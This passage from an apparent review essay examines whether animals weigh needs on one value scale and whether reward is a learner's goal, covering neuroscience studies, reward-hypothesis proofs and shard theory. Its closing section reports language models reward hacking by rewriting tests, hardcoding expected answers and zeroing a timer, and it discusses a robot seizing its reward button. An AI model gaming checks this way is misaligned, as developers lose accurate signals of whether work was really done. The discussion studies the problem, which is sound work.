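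Some neurons favour one need while suppressing another. *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* reports that activating one set of neurons in flies increased the search for water and reduced feeding. *The parasubthalamic nucleus refeeding ensemble delays feeding initiation and hastens water drinking* (Dunning, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons with similar effects in mice. Hunger can also affect which action an animal takes by changing what it senses. Devineni and Scaplen report that flies become more sensitive to sugar within six hours of losing access to food, but take at least 24 hours to become less sensitive to bitterness, which can be a sign of poison. A fly therefore starts to risk eating bitter food only when it is close to starving.

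In rodents, the lateral hypothalamus seems to help balance feeding against company and safety. *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) reviews experiments on its leptin-receptor neurons. These are the type whose activity resembled motivation in Kim and colleagues' recordings. Activating them reduced eating in moderately hungry mice but not in very hungry ones, and made mice seek the company of females even when short of food or water. In places that made mice anxious, activating the same neurons helped them to eat. The neurons' effect depends on which motives are competing, so it would be hard to describe them as the unit that stands for eating in a contest between motives.

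Korotkova also describes a distinctive rhythm in the lateral hypothalamus that begins about two seconds before an animal changes its behaviour. When researchers disrupted this activity, animals got stuck in what they were doing, such as eating or pursuing another animal. This looks like evidence for a switching mechanism, which Richman and colleagues' model lacks. But their model could also explain the result, because its state gets stuck in one well when there is too little noise. The disruption may have removed the fluctuations that normally let the state escape. It would help to know whether triggering the rhythm in the middle of a long bout of one behaviour makes an animal switch to another.

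### One scale of value with a cost of switching

Much of this evidence favours the competing-preferences account. Different neurons detect different needs, some circuits promote one behaviour at the expense of another, and a mouse's next choice depends more on what it was already doing than on which need is greater. But the motives aren't fully separate. Courtship and fighting share the pC1 neurons, and hunger acts partly through the dopamine system. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) shows that AgRP neurons increase the dopamine response to food and suppress the response to other rewards.

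A defender of the reward-signal account could therefore say that hunger and thirst only set the values of food and water on one scale, and that the mice persist because switching carries a penalty. In the simplest version, a mouse switches when the other reward is worth more than the current one by at least the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 8 and each drop lowers the value of that reward by 1. Just after a switch, the new reward is worth 8 more than the other, and it takes 16 drops to make it worth 8 less. This gives the right average bout length, but it would make every bout exactly 16 choices long, and the real bouts varied far too much to fit that.

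Adding chance solves this problem. If the mouse chooses by the softmax rule with β set to 1:

chance of repeating = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(value of the same reward + cost of switching − value of the other)))

When the two rewards have equal value, a switching penalty of 2.73 gives a 0.939 chance of repeating and a 0.061 chance of switching. This produces the same widely varying bouts, again averaging about 16. If food becomes worth 1 more than water, the mouse repeats food 98 per cent of the time and water 85 per cent, similar to the effect of needs in the experiment. The bouts alone therefore can't show that the mice had competing motives rather than a single scale of value.

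Other results are harder for this version to explain. Licking left is about as easy as licking right, so it is unclear what the cost would be. Richman and colleagues found similar bouts in freely moving mice. These mice crossed the centre of a chamber after every reward, where they were equally far from the food and water levers, so any cost would have to be mental. A fixed cost also doesn't explain why mice switched more after a longer wait. Finally, brain activity before the odour became less predictive just before a switch, which shouldn't happen if chance entered only at the moment of choice.

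The defender could reply that the brain compares the values continuously, with noise, and that each comparison starts from the result of the last. This would explain the waiting and the brain activity. But such a model would closely resemble the two-unit circuit described earlier, with the values of food and water as its inputs. Richman and colleagues tested their model against one with forced switches, but not against a model of this kind. Their results are evidence against the idea that a mouse works out its preference afresh at every choice, but they leave open whether the inputs to the competition are values on one scale or the strengths of separate motives.

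A better test would change one reward while keeping the other need constant. *A model of naturalistic decision making in preference tests* notes that foraging animals spend less time at a food source when better ones are within easy reach. If equally thirsty mice drank in shorter bouts when the food was tastier, the food's appeal must affect how long they drink, so the two motives couldn't be fully independent. However, mutual inhibition and a shared scale of value both predict this result. Distinguishing these two explanations would require a set of choices that no single ranking of the options could produce.

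## Must competing options be measured on one scale of value?

If a rat consistently chose water over food, food over salt, and salt over water, no single ranking could explain its choices. If each option had one numerical value and the rat always took the higher-valued option, water would have a higher value than food, and food a higher value than salt. Water would then have a higher value than salt, so the rat would not choose salt over water.

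Choices can form a cycle like this even when each of them looks sensible. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of three apartments that differ in size, location and rent:

| | Size | Location | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First apartment | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Second apartment | Worst | Middle | Best |
| Third apartment | Best | Worst | Middle |

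Someone who compares three apartments in pairs and picks the one that is better on more features will choose the first over the second for its location and size, the second over the third for its location and rent, and the third over the first for its rent and size.

### When one number is enough

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number for each option can capture an agent's preferences. Their conditions cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply them to an agent that compares whole histories of what it might observe and do:

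| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |

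Continuity shows how to find the numbers. Suppose a rat's best outcome is sugar solution, with a value of 1, and its worst is getting nothing, with a value of 0. If the rat is indifferent between a guaranteed food pellet and a 70 per cent chance of the solution, the pellet is worth 0.7. If it is indifferent between plain water and a 35 per cent chance of the solution, water is worth 0.35. The rat should then also be indifferent between water and a 50 per cent chance of a pellet, since 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

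The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the pellet is still twice as far above nothing on the scale as the water is. A scale that gives these relative distances is called cardinal, while an ordinal scale gives only the order of the options.

Reasonable agents might violate some of these conditions. A person who wouldn't accept even a tiny risk of death for a cup of coffee violates continuity. Someone who neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers think can't be compared in this way.

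### From one number to a sum of rewards

The reward hypothesis described earlier is about a *sum* of rewards that arrive step by step, so assigning a number to each history is not enough. Bowling and colleagues show that the four conditions trivially allow such a sum, because we can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the value of the whole history. But an agent might then have to remember everything that has happened to it to work out its latest reward.

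For the reward to depend only on the latest experience, the agent's preferences must meet a fifth condition. Suppose the agent has some experience t and then one of two possible futures, A or B:

value(t, then A) − value(t, then B) = γ(t) × (value(A) − value(B))

Here γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. In other words, having t first may shrink the difference between the futures but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when we can write them as

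value(t, then A) = reward(t) + γ(t) × value(A)

A rat that likes dry pellets only after a drink would break the fifth condition. Suppose eating a pellet is worth 1 less than resting if the rat hasn't drunk, and 1 more if it has. With drinking as t, the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is γ × (−1), so γ would have to be −1. The problem disappears if the rat's experience of eating includes whether its mouth is dry, because the two meals are then different experiences and can have different rewards.

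Bowling and colleagues therefore conclude that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that meet the five conditions, without accepting or rejecting it for all goals. Whether an animal's goals meet those conditions is a separate question.

### A task that simple rewards can't express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that some tasks, defined as sets of acceptable policies, can't be expressed by any Markov reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

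A small example shows how this can happen. An animal goes out to a feeding site by a left or right path, and comes home by a left or right path. To avoid an ambush, it should come home by the path it didn't take on the way out. Call the rewards for going out left and right *a* and *b*, and those for coming home left and right *c* and *d*:

| Out | Home | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
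| Left | Right | Yes | a + d |
| Right | Left | Yes | b + c |
| Left | Left | No | a + c |
| Right | Right | No | b + d |

If both acceptable trips are optimal, then left and right are both optimal on the way out and on the way home, so going left twice or right twice must also be optimal. The two acceptable trips together earn *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable trip earns 10, the unacceptable trips earn 20 between them, so they can't both earn less than 10. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor.

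Abel and colleagues discuss a related task in which three of the four policies are acceptable. In the example, the animal could do anything except go right twice. No Markov reward can make the three acceptable trips equally good without making the fourth just as good. But if the three only have to be better than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each left turn is enough, since the four trips then earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. The ambush task is harder because no rewards can put both acceptable trips above both unacceptable ones.

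Adding memory solves the problem. If the animal's state at the feeding site includes the path it took to get there, it can receive a reward of 1 for coming home the other way and 0 for coming home the same way. Goals written as programs provide this memory by keeping track of what has already happened. But each left-or-right choice the animal has to remember doubles the number of states, so remembering 20 choices would multiply the number by more than a million.

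Another solution is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of rewards can always pick out the acceptable policies, provided that the policies don't involve chance. In the ambush task, one reward could count left turns and another right turns, and a trip would be acceptable if it earned at least one of each. Adding the two counts would not distinguish acceptable trips from unacceptable ones, since every trip has two turns.

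These results are compatible with a single scale of value. One number could still rate each complete trip, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. But that number can't be built by simply adding up rewards for individual steps that the animal doesn't remember.

### Monkeys that trade one juice for another

An animal whose preferences fit one scale of value may not have such a scale in its brain. The economist Milton Friedman compared people making economic choices to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if by calculating the angles but needn't know any geometry. Neuroscientists have tried to find out whether the brain actually calculates values on one scale.

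In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Researchers can work out from many such choices how much a monkey values one juice relative to the other. If it chooses one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B when offered both, then a drop of A is worth three times as much to it as a drop of B.

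*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes the three groups of neurons that this line of research identified. "Offer value" cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen juice" cells to which juice the monkey chooses, and "chosen value" cells to the value of the chosen option. For the monkey in the example, a chosen value cell should respond about equally to one drop of A and three drops of B. The three groups therefore seem to carry both the inputs and the outputs that a comparison of values would have.

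In an experiment published in 2020, Ballesta and colleagues tested whether this activity affects choice by stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex with electric current. Offer value cells adjust to the range of values in a session, so they can use their full range of firing whether the values span a small range or a large one. Suppose the offers of juice A span 10 units of value and those of juice B span 4. If the current increases firing by a tenth of its range, it should act like an extra 1 unit for A but only 0.4 for B, and so shift choices towards A. Moderate currents did shift choices towards the juice with the larger range, which is good evidence that more firing works like more value. Because the cells adjust, the same increase in firing represents different amounts of value in different sessions, so anything that uses their signals has to take the range into account.

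The 2022 experiment used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamps, in two monkeys that saw the offers one after the other. The monkeys' exchange rates didn't change noticeably. But stimulation during the second offer, though not the first, made their choices less consistent, so they more often took the juice that was worth less to them. The researchers conclude that stimulation disturbed the comparison of values, which can't begin until the second offer appears, but not the values themselves. Stimulation didn't increase task errors or slow the monkeys' responses, so they probably weren't just losing interest. Ballesta and colleagues accept that other areas may also help with the comparison.

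Results in rodents are mixed. Ballesta and colleagues describe an experiment in which inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted mice's choices between juices. The mice instead used strategies such as repeating their last choice or licking on one side. But in 2017, Matthew Gardner and colleagues found that inactivating the outer part of the area in rats disrupted their response to devaluation but not their practised choices between foods. The same group later found that the area did matter when rats first had to choose between a new pair of familiar foods. Perhaps the area helps to work out preferences that other parts of the brain can then use without it.

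Artificial neural networks trained with reward can develop units that resemble the offer value and chosen value cells. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 networks to choose between goods that differed in amount and sometimes in probability. All 20 developed such units, along with others that signalled the choice. When the researchers removed the connections among a network's units, the network still carried information about value but could no longer choose. However, they had assigned each good a fixed value and trained the networks to predict future reward as well as to choose. The result therefore shows what a brain built around a scale of value might look like, but it does not show that a brain needs such a scale.

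### The case against value in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not normally compute values. By "value" they mean the worth of a particular thing on a cardinal scale that applies to every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is on offer. They accept that a brain can compute such values when it has to, but doubt that it usually chooses this way.

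Many choices don't require a single scale of value. A very thirsty person will choose an orange over a car, and someone who needs to travel will choose the car, without working out what either is worth. Other choices can be made with a heuristic, or shortcut. For example, someone using the priority heuristic compares options on one feature and considers another only if the first doesn't settle the choice. When honeybees look for a new home, each scout checks perhaps three or four of about 20 features of a site and reports back, and the decision emerges as scouts build support for competing sites. A scout's report is loosely related to the quality of the site, but no bee adds up all the relevant features.

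Hayden and Niv also think researchers have misread the recordings. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better but strongly when it was worse. This suggests that the responses reflect the result of a comparison, so they can't also be the values being compared. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found responses that stayed much the same when the alternatives changed, but Hayden and Niv say most findings show at least some dependence on the alternatives. They add that some of the cells may signal which reward is coming rather than its value, since the two are easily confused in experiments with only a few rewards.

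They propose a stricter test. If cells encode value on a cardinal scale, their response to two new cues shown together, each of which predicts 0.1 millilitres of juice, should match their response to a single cue that predicts 0.2 millilitres. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test. A match would be hard to explain as a signal of identity, because the animal would never have seen the combination before.

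One alternative to measuring options on a single scale is that animals learn directly what to do. In the "actor-critic" method, one part of a system predicts how much reward to expect in a situation, and another part makes an action more likely when it turns out better than predicted. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The system may end up always choosing the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This behavior is optimal, but you can't tell from the tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

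People sometimes choose as if they had learned tendencies like these. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned to choose the better of two rewarding options and the better of two punishing ones. When the researchers offered them the worse rewarding option against the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, though it was worse on average. If, for example, the rewarding option won a point 25 per cent of the time and the punishing one lost a point 25 per cent of the time, they would be choosing an average loss of 0.25 points over an average gain of 0.25.

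A tendency to pick whichever option had been the better of its pair would explain this result, but so would a scale that rates each option relative to its pair's average. The rewarding pair averages +0.5, so its worse option scores 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The punishing pair averages −0.5, so its better option scores −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25. The experiment is therefore evidence against values that stay the same in every context, but not against relative values like these.

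### A currency for learning, and one for choosing how to choose

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that critics have attacked too simple a version of the view. On his account, a common currency must show how much better one option is than another, but the brain need not consult it at every decision.

Sripada distinguishes a currency used when making a decision from one used during learning. A system that learns action tendencies directly still needs a measure of how well its actions turned out. If it strengthens a tendency more after a total reward of 10 than after a total of 5, that total puts food, safety and every other reward on one scale. He therefore thinks that supposedly value-free methods support the common currency view.

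He also argues that the learned tendencies convey information about value, because they show which action maximises it. This is less convincing, because his own definition requires a currency to show *how much* better one option is than another, and tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 show only which option is best.

The point about learning is stronger, but it changes what the view claims. A single signal could train an animal's preferences without being the scale on which the animal compares its options. Hayden and Niv can accept this, and they acknowledge that learning from a sum of different rewards seems to require some common measure. The remaining question is whether one signal trains everything. Greenstreet and colleagues found action prediction errors in mice that strengthen responses regardless of reward, which suggests that it doesn't.

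Sripada next distinguishes a currency for options from a currency for whole systems. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system of learned tendencies recommends B without assigning values. The brain can't compare those values with a recommendation, but it could compare how well it does by following each system.

For example, suppose planning finds the better of two options 90 per cent of the time and habit finds it 70 per cent of the time, and the time and effort of planning reduce its value by 1.5. If a correct choice earns 10 and a wrong one earns nothing, planning is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.5 and habit is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so planning is better. If a correct choice earns only 5, planning is worth 3 and habit 3.5, so habit is better. Sripada cites experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues in which people relied more on planning when the stakes were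 higher, but not when planning gave no advantage in accuracy. A simple rule of relying more on planning when rewards are larger wouldn't explain that exception.

He treats heuristics similarly. He concedes that someone using a heuristic doesn't choose directly by the overall value of the options, but argues that people learn which heuristic to use from how well each has worked. This seems plausible for people who meet the same kind of problem repeatedly. But to judge how well a system or heuristic has worked, the brain needs some way to compare the results. If one strategy tends to bring food and another tends to bring safety, comparing the strategies raises the same problem as comparing food with safety.

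### When a third option changes the choice

People's preferences between two options can depend on what else is available. Sripada describes two job candidates whom people like about equally, though A has the better personality and B has the better work ethic. Adding a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, takes many choices away from A but few from B.

The softmax rule described earlier doesn't predict this. If A and B have equal values, the rule gives each a probability of a half. Adding S with the same value gives each of the three a probability of a third, so A and B should lose equal support.

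Sripada answers by distinguishing axiomatic from mechanistic currencies. In economics, a utility function summarises choices that already meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so inconsistent choices can rule it out. In a mechanistic theory, value is something the brain assembles in order to choose, and that process can produce inconsistent choices.

His example is multi-attribute decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves at random from one feature to another, and evidence for each option builds up until one of them reaches a threshold. In a simplified version, a person attends mainly to personality in half of their decisions and to work ethic in the other half. B wins whenever the focus is on work ethic. A and S share the wins when it is on personality:

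| Candidates | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | – |
| A, B and S | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The theory explains the effect even though it assumes that evidence about different features is added up on a common scale. So Sripada is right that inconsistent choices don't rule out a scale in the brain. But the totals on this scale aren't fixed, because they depend on the other options and on where a person's attention happens to go. Hayden and Niv argue against fixed values, so to that extent they aren't rejecting what Sripada defends.

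Defenders of a mechanistic currency also need to say which patterns of choice would count against it, since attention and noise can produce many patterns. Sripada accepts this and says the view would be false in any area where good evidence showed that people chose by fixed rules or by rank alone. Behaviour won't always provide that evidence, because some heuristics produce nearly the same choices as adding up values would.

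### Options without a common scale

Walasek and Brown reject the assumption that evidence about different features can always be added up. They hold that people compare options only with respect to a "covering value", such as how good someone is at research. Suppose one candidate for a university post scores 62 on a measure of research influence and 4 out of 10 for teaching, while another scores 40 and 7. We can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown think there may be no further scale for weighing 22 points of research influence against 3 points of teaching, in which case the two values are *incommensurable*.

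If they are right, ranking the candidates on each value is enough. Knowing exactly how far one is ahead doesn't help, because there is no way to trade the differences off. But when people choose by combining ranks, cycles like the one with the apartments can appear. Walasek and Brown connect this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that no method of combining several rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions and always give a consistent overall ranking. Arrow had in mind voters' rankings of policies, but the theorem also applies to rankings of apartments by different features.

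Walasek and Brown explain many changes of preference as shifts in which covering value a person has in mind. They predict that the effects of adding a third option would disappear if an experimenter told people which value to use, for example by asking them to choose a phone for its battery life. That result wouldn't show that the values are incommensurable, because decision field theory makes much the same prediction. A person who attends only to battery life will consistently prefer the phone whose battery lasts longest.

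People do make such choices, as when a university appoints someone. Walasek and Brown argue that this doesn't show that people weigh everything on one scale, because someone can choose by attending to one value or by following a rule.

A small improvement can help distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. If a committee is exactly indifferent between the two candidates, slightly raising one candidate's research score should make the committee prefer that candidate. If it still has no preference after the score rises from 62 to 63, the candidates can't have been exactly equal before. A defender of a common scale could reply that the scale is noisy, so the committee doesn't notice a one-point difference. But the committee might stay undecided even after a larger improvement, one it would easily notice if the candidates differed only in research. The defender would then have to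 explain why comparing across values adds so much noise.

The juice experiments don't help much here, because both juices quench thirst. A monkey could have a stable exchange rate between them even if it had no way to weigh thirst against hunger or fear. Sripada cites more relevant brain-scan studies, in which activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rose with the value of goods as different as food, money and attractive faces, and in some cases predicted how people traded one for another. But as Hayden and Niv point out, valuable things also attract attention and prepare people to act, which could produce the same activity.

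A more informative test would check whether an animal's exchange rates between different needs are consistent. Suppose a rat that is hungry, thirsty and cold will give up two drops of water for a food pellet, and three seconds of warmth for a drop of water. If these amounts are too small to change its needs much, a common scale implies that it should give up 2 × 3 = 6 seconds of warmth for a pellet. If its motives instead compete in pairs, with no shared measure, the rate between food and warmth could be anything. Consistent rates across many such sets of three needs would be hard to explain without something that works like a common scale.

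## Does an agent that learns from reward have reward as its goal?

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a brief electric current. With the electrode in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, some rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, although the current gave them neither food nor water. If rats compare food, water and warmth on a common scale, these rats were apparently working for a high value on that scale, and not only for the things they compare on it.

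The current may only have strengthened whatever the rats had done just before it, which was pressing the lever. They would then press because current had followed pressing in the past, without representing more current as a goal. An experimenter could test this by making a chain deliver the current instead of the lever. Once a rat had learned of the change, it should go to the chain if it wants the current, but a rat acting from habit should keep returning to the lever for a while.

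Alternatively, the current may have made the lever attractive by producing wanting without liking, as dopamine seems to do. Each press would then renew a strong urge to press again, but the current would have created that urge. The rats worked for the current only after they had received some, so the experiment doesn't show that rats seek a signal in their own brains whenever they eat or drink.

### What reward does to a learner

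The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar argument about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. By this definition, a person would be a reward optimizer if they preferred the brain's reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal, even if they had no concept of reward.

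In his example, someone goes out for pizza with friends after work. They think it will be fun to see their friends and remember that the pizza shop is nearby, and when a slice is in front of them, they raise it to their mouth. The taste triggers reward, which makes these thoughts and decisions more likely in similar situations. None of these thoughts or decisions was about reward, so the person's interest in friends and pizza grows stronger. If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger too, and they would have become a little more like a reward optimizer.

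Turner had in mind "policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly. In a simple version, after each action:

new tendency = old tendency + learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of that action)

Suppose a robot's tendencies to pick up a piece of rubbish and to ignore it both start at 0, so it is equally likely to do either. It picks the rubbish up and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the tendency to pick up rubbish rises to 0.1 and the tendency to ignore it falls to −0.1. The softmax rule then gives a 55 per cent chance that the robot will pick up the next piece. The reward changed the two tendencies, but the robot uses only the tendencies themselves to make its next choice.

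Now suppose a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, and the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand this. It could seize the button and reward itself, but it isn't clear why it would want to, because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish. It might even avoid the button, since it could foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid "wireheading", or stimulating their own reward systems directly, for the same reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, doesn't want to become a person who cares only about the stimulation.

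Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but those agents need not seek reward. Turner notes that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches the one red object in a room, training favours robots that seek red objects just as much as robots that seek reward.

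Mathematical proofs show that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but these proofs typically assume that the agent tries everything. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 1,000 and takes 100 steps to reach. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, it is worth about 1,000 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6 now, so an agent that had learned every value correctly would give up a single reward of 1 at home to set off for it. But a real agent may never discover the drug, and one that tried every possible action would soon do something fatal.

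Turner's argument shows that reward needn't become an agent's goal, but not that it rarely will. He acknowledges that some people care about reward for its own sake. He also thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Pleasure isn't the same as the learning signal, but that preference would still count somewhat against the idea that people mainly come to want the things that reward followed.

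### How a child comes to want juice

In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into a theory of human values called shard theory. According to the overview *Shard Theory*, innate circuits deep in the brain supply reward, and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out largely untrained and learns from that reward.

Their main example is a child who learns to want juice. A baby is born with a circuit that releases reward when the baby tastes something sweet. It waves its arms and happens to bring some juice to its mouth. The reward strengthens whatever in its brain led to the movement, such as a link between seeing juice close by and reaching out. Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what it will see, and it comes to represent juice as something that still exists when out of sight. Turning round to find the juice then gets rewarded too. When the child is old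 enough to plan, these learned links favour plans that end in drinking juice, such as walking to the kitchen.

This influence is a "shard". It responds to juice, and it is strongest in situations like those in which reward shaped it. Other rewards leave other shards, which bid for and against the child's plans. With made-up numbers, here are the bids of a child who can see some juice while playing with a friend:

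| Plan | Juice shard | Friendship shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the game to drink juice | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Carry on playing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bring the juice to the game | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The child brings the juice to the game. If the juice were in a cupboard and the juice shard were only a quarter as active, the totals would be −2, 2 and 1.75, so the child would keep playing.

Shard theory combines parts of both accounts of directed behaviour. Reward trains the child, as in the reward-signal account, but a set of competing preferences directs the child's behaviour. The bids for each plan in the table add up to one total, which measures support for the plan rather than how much reward the child expects.

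### Learning to look for reward

An important objection is that training by reward can produce an agent that pursues reward on its own. Suppose a simple network learns to choose the left of two levers because it gives a reward more often. If training stops and the levers' reward rates are then swapped, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely. Suppose instead that the network has a memory and receives a record of its own choices and rewards, and that the rates swap from time to time during training. This network can learn to change levers after a run of failures, and it will continue to do so after training stops.

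Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they have just swapped. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99, and each failure on the lever that was better is four times as likely if they have swapped. The odds are 64 to 99 after three failures in a row and 256 to 99 after four, so it is best to change levers after the fourth. A network that does this is tracking reward as it acts, even though its training method only adjusted tendencies.

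This shows that Turner's conclusion doesn't follow from the training method alone. It is less clear that reward is the network's goal, because the network might be using reward as evidence of which lever works. A thirsty rat also switches levers when the water stops, and we don't conclude that it wants a signal in its brain more than water.

A model-based agent plans by predicting the reward of each option, so it will press the button if it predicts more reward from that than from picking up rubbish. But it has to learn what predicts reward, and in the robot's training, a tidy floor and a pressed button always occurred together. On the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the two cues would divide the value in proportion to how readily the robot learned about each. With learning rates of 0.3 for the tidy floor and 0.1 for the button, the floor would end up with a value of 0.75 and the button with 0.25.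 If the robot had already learned about the floor before it noticed the button, the button would gain no value, as in the blocking experiments with rats. So a planner can pursue the reward it predicts and still leave the button alone. This defence depends on the order of learning, however, and it fails for an agent that knows about rewards and buttons from the start.

### What the genes supply, and what a shard is

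Pope and Turner think genes can specify a response to sweetness but not to something like death. The idea of death forms during a person's life, in a part of the brain whose location genes can't specify in advance, so genes can't link fear to it directly. Critics point out that even political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner answers that mathematical ability is also heritable, and nobody thinks genes contain mathematics. Genes may only influence how different parts of the brain learn.

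That is a reasonable reply about politics, but shard theory doesn't explain as easily why Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever as soon as they were short of sodium. The theory is compatible with an innate circuit for the taste of salt, but no past reward had strengthened the rats' approach to the lever, so influences left by earlier rewards can't be the whole explanation.

Critics have also asked what a shard is physically. Pope and Turner don't specify how many neurons one contains, whether a neuron can move from one shard to another, or how to tell one large shard from two small ones. The theory predicts, for instance, that people will be more deferential around a man in a laboratory coat than around a small dog, because authority figures have rewarded their deference in the past, but almost any theory of learning predicts this. Until someone can identify a shard without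 relying on the behaviour it is supposed to explain, the theory's defenders can account for any surprising choice by adding another shard.

### Values that the reward signal leaves out

Even if we knew everything about an agent's rewards, we might not know what it values. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that some of an agent's values lie in how it divides up its options and the situations it might be in. The paper's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer sees any significance in the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch.

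The question she asks can change what she learns. Suppose the rewards of four meals are as follows:

| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 1 | 3 |
| Dairy | 5 | 3 |

If Masha has eaten each meal equally often and divides the meals into meat and dairy, meat has an average reward of 2 and dairy 4, so she chooses dairy. If she divides them into spicy and mild, both average 3 and she has no preference. The rewards are the same in both cases, so they can't explain why she has a preference only in the first.

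The paper argues that people's divisions affect their decisions too much for us to leave them out of what a person values, which is a reason not to dismiss Masha's question as only a habit of thought. It accepts that an ideal agent could work out the most useful divisions from its explicit values and its beliefs, and that the divisions would then add nothing, but it argues that people's divisions have several other sources. This shows that reward doesn't determine choice by itself. It is more doubtful that Masha still cares about the old rule, since she might happily drop the question if someone pointed it out.

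*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about value. Light on the retina helps the brain judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, a reward signal updates the brain's estimate of how good something is, and the agent pursues the good thing. Wireheading would be like deliberately creating an optical illusion, and an agent that knew the signal's source could disregard it.

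On this theory, learning still works if the signals are right on average. If a food is worth 2 and produces signals of 1, 3 and 2, the estimate settles around 2. But if sugar is worth 1 and always produces a signal of 5, more experience won't correct the mistake. De Font-Reaulx therefore agrees with Turner that the signal isn't the goal, but he thinks the mind pursues a single quantity, which he calls basic value. He defines it by its role in regulating motivation and says it need not correspond to anything in the world. This makes it hard to say what the signal gets wrong when a rat stimulates its own brain. The current does motivate the rat, so the theory needs another standard by which the rat is mistaken.

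### Artificial agents that reason about their graders

Developers often train language models with an automatic grader that rewards them, for example, when their code passes a set of tests. Some models learn to rewrite the tests or to write the expected answers into their code, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies the problem in simple grid worlds, suggests that it results from capable models optimising an imperfect stand-in for what their designers want.

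Some people took reward hacking as evidence against Turner's view. He replied in 2025 that exploiting a badly specified task isn't the same as seeking reward. A model that writes in the expected answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it needn't care about the score the grader gives. He also warned against relying on models' written reasoning. A model that mentions getting a high reward might mean only that it wants to do well, be imitating what people have written about AI, or want the reward as a means to something else.

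The distinction isn't always clear. One model, told to make a program run faster, altered the timer so that it showed zero. The timer could be part of the task or part of the system that measures success. Critics also doubt that the distinction matters much in practice, because a model whose goal is to pass whatever check it faces will behave much like one whose goal is reward, except in the rare cases where it can change the reward directly. Turner himself now thinks reward seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

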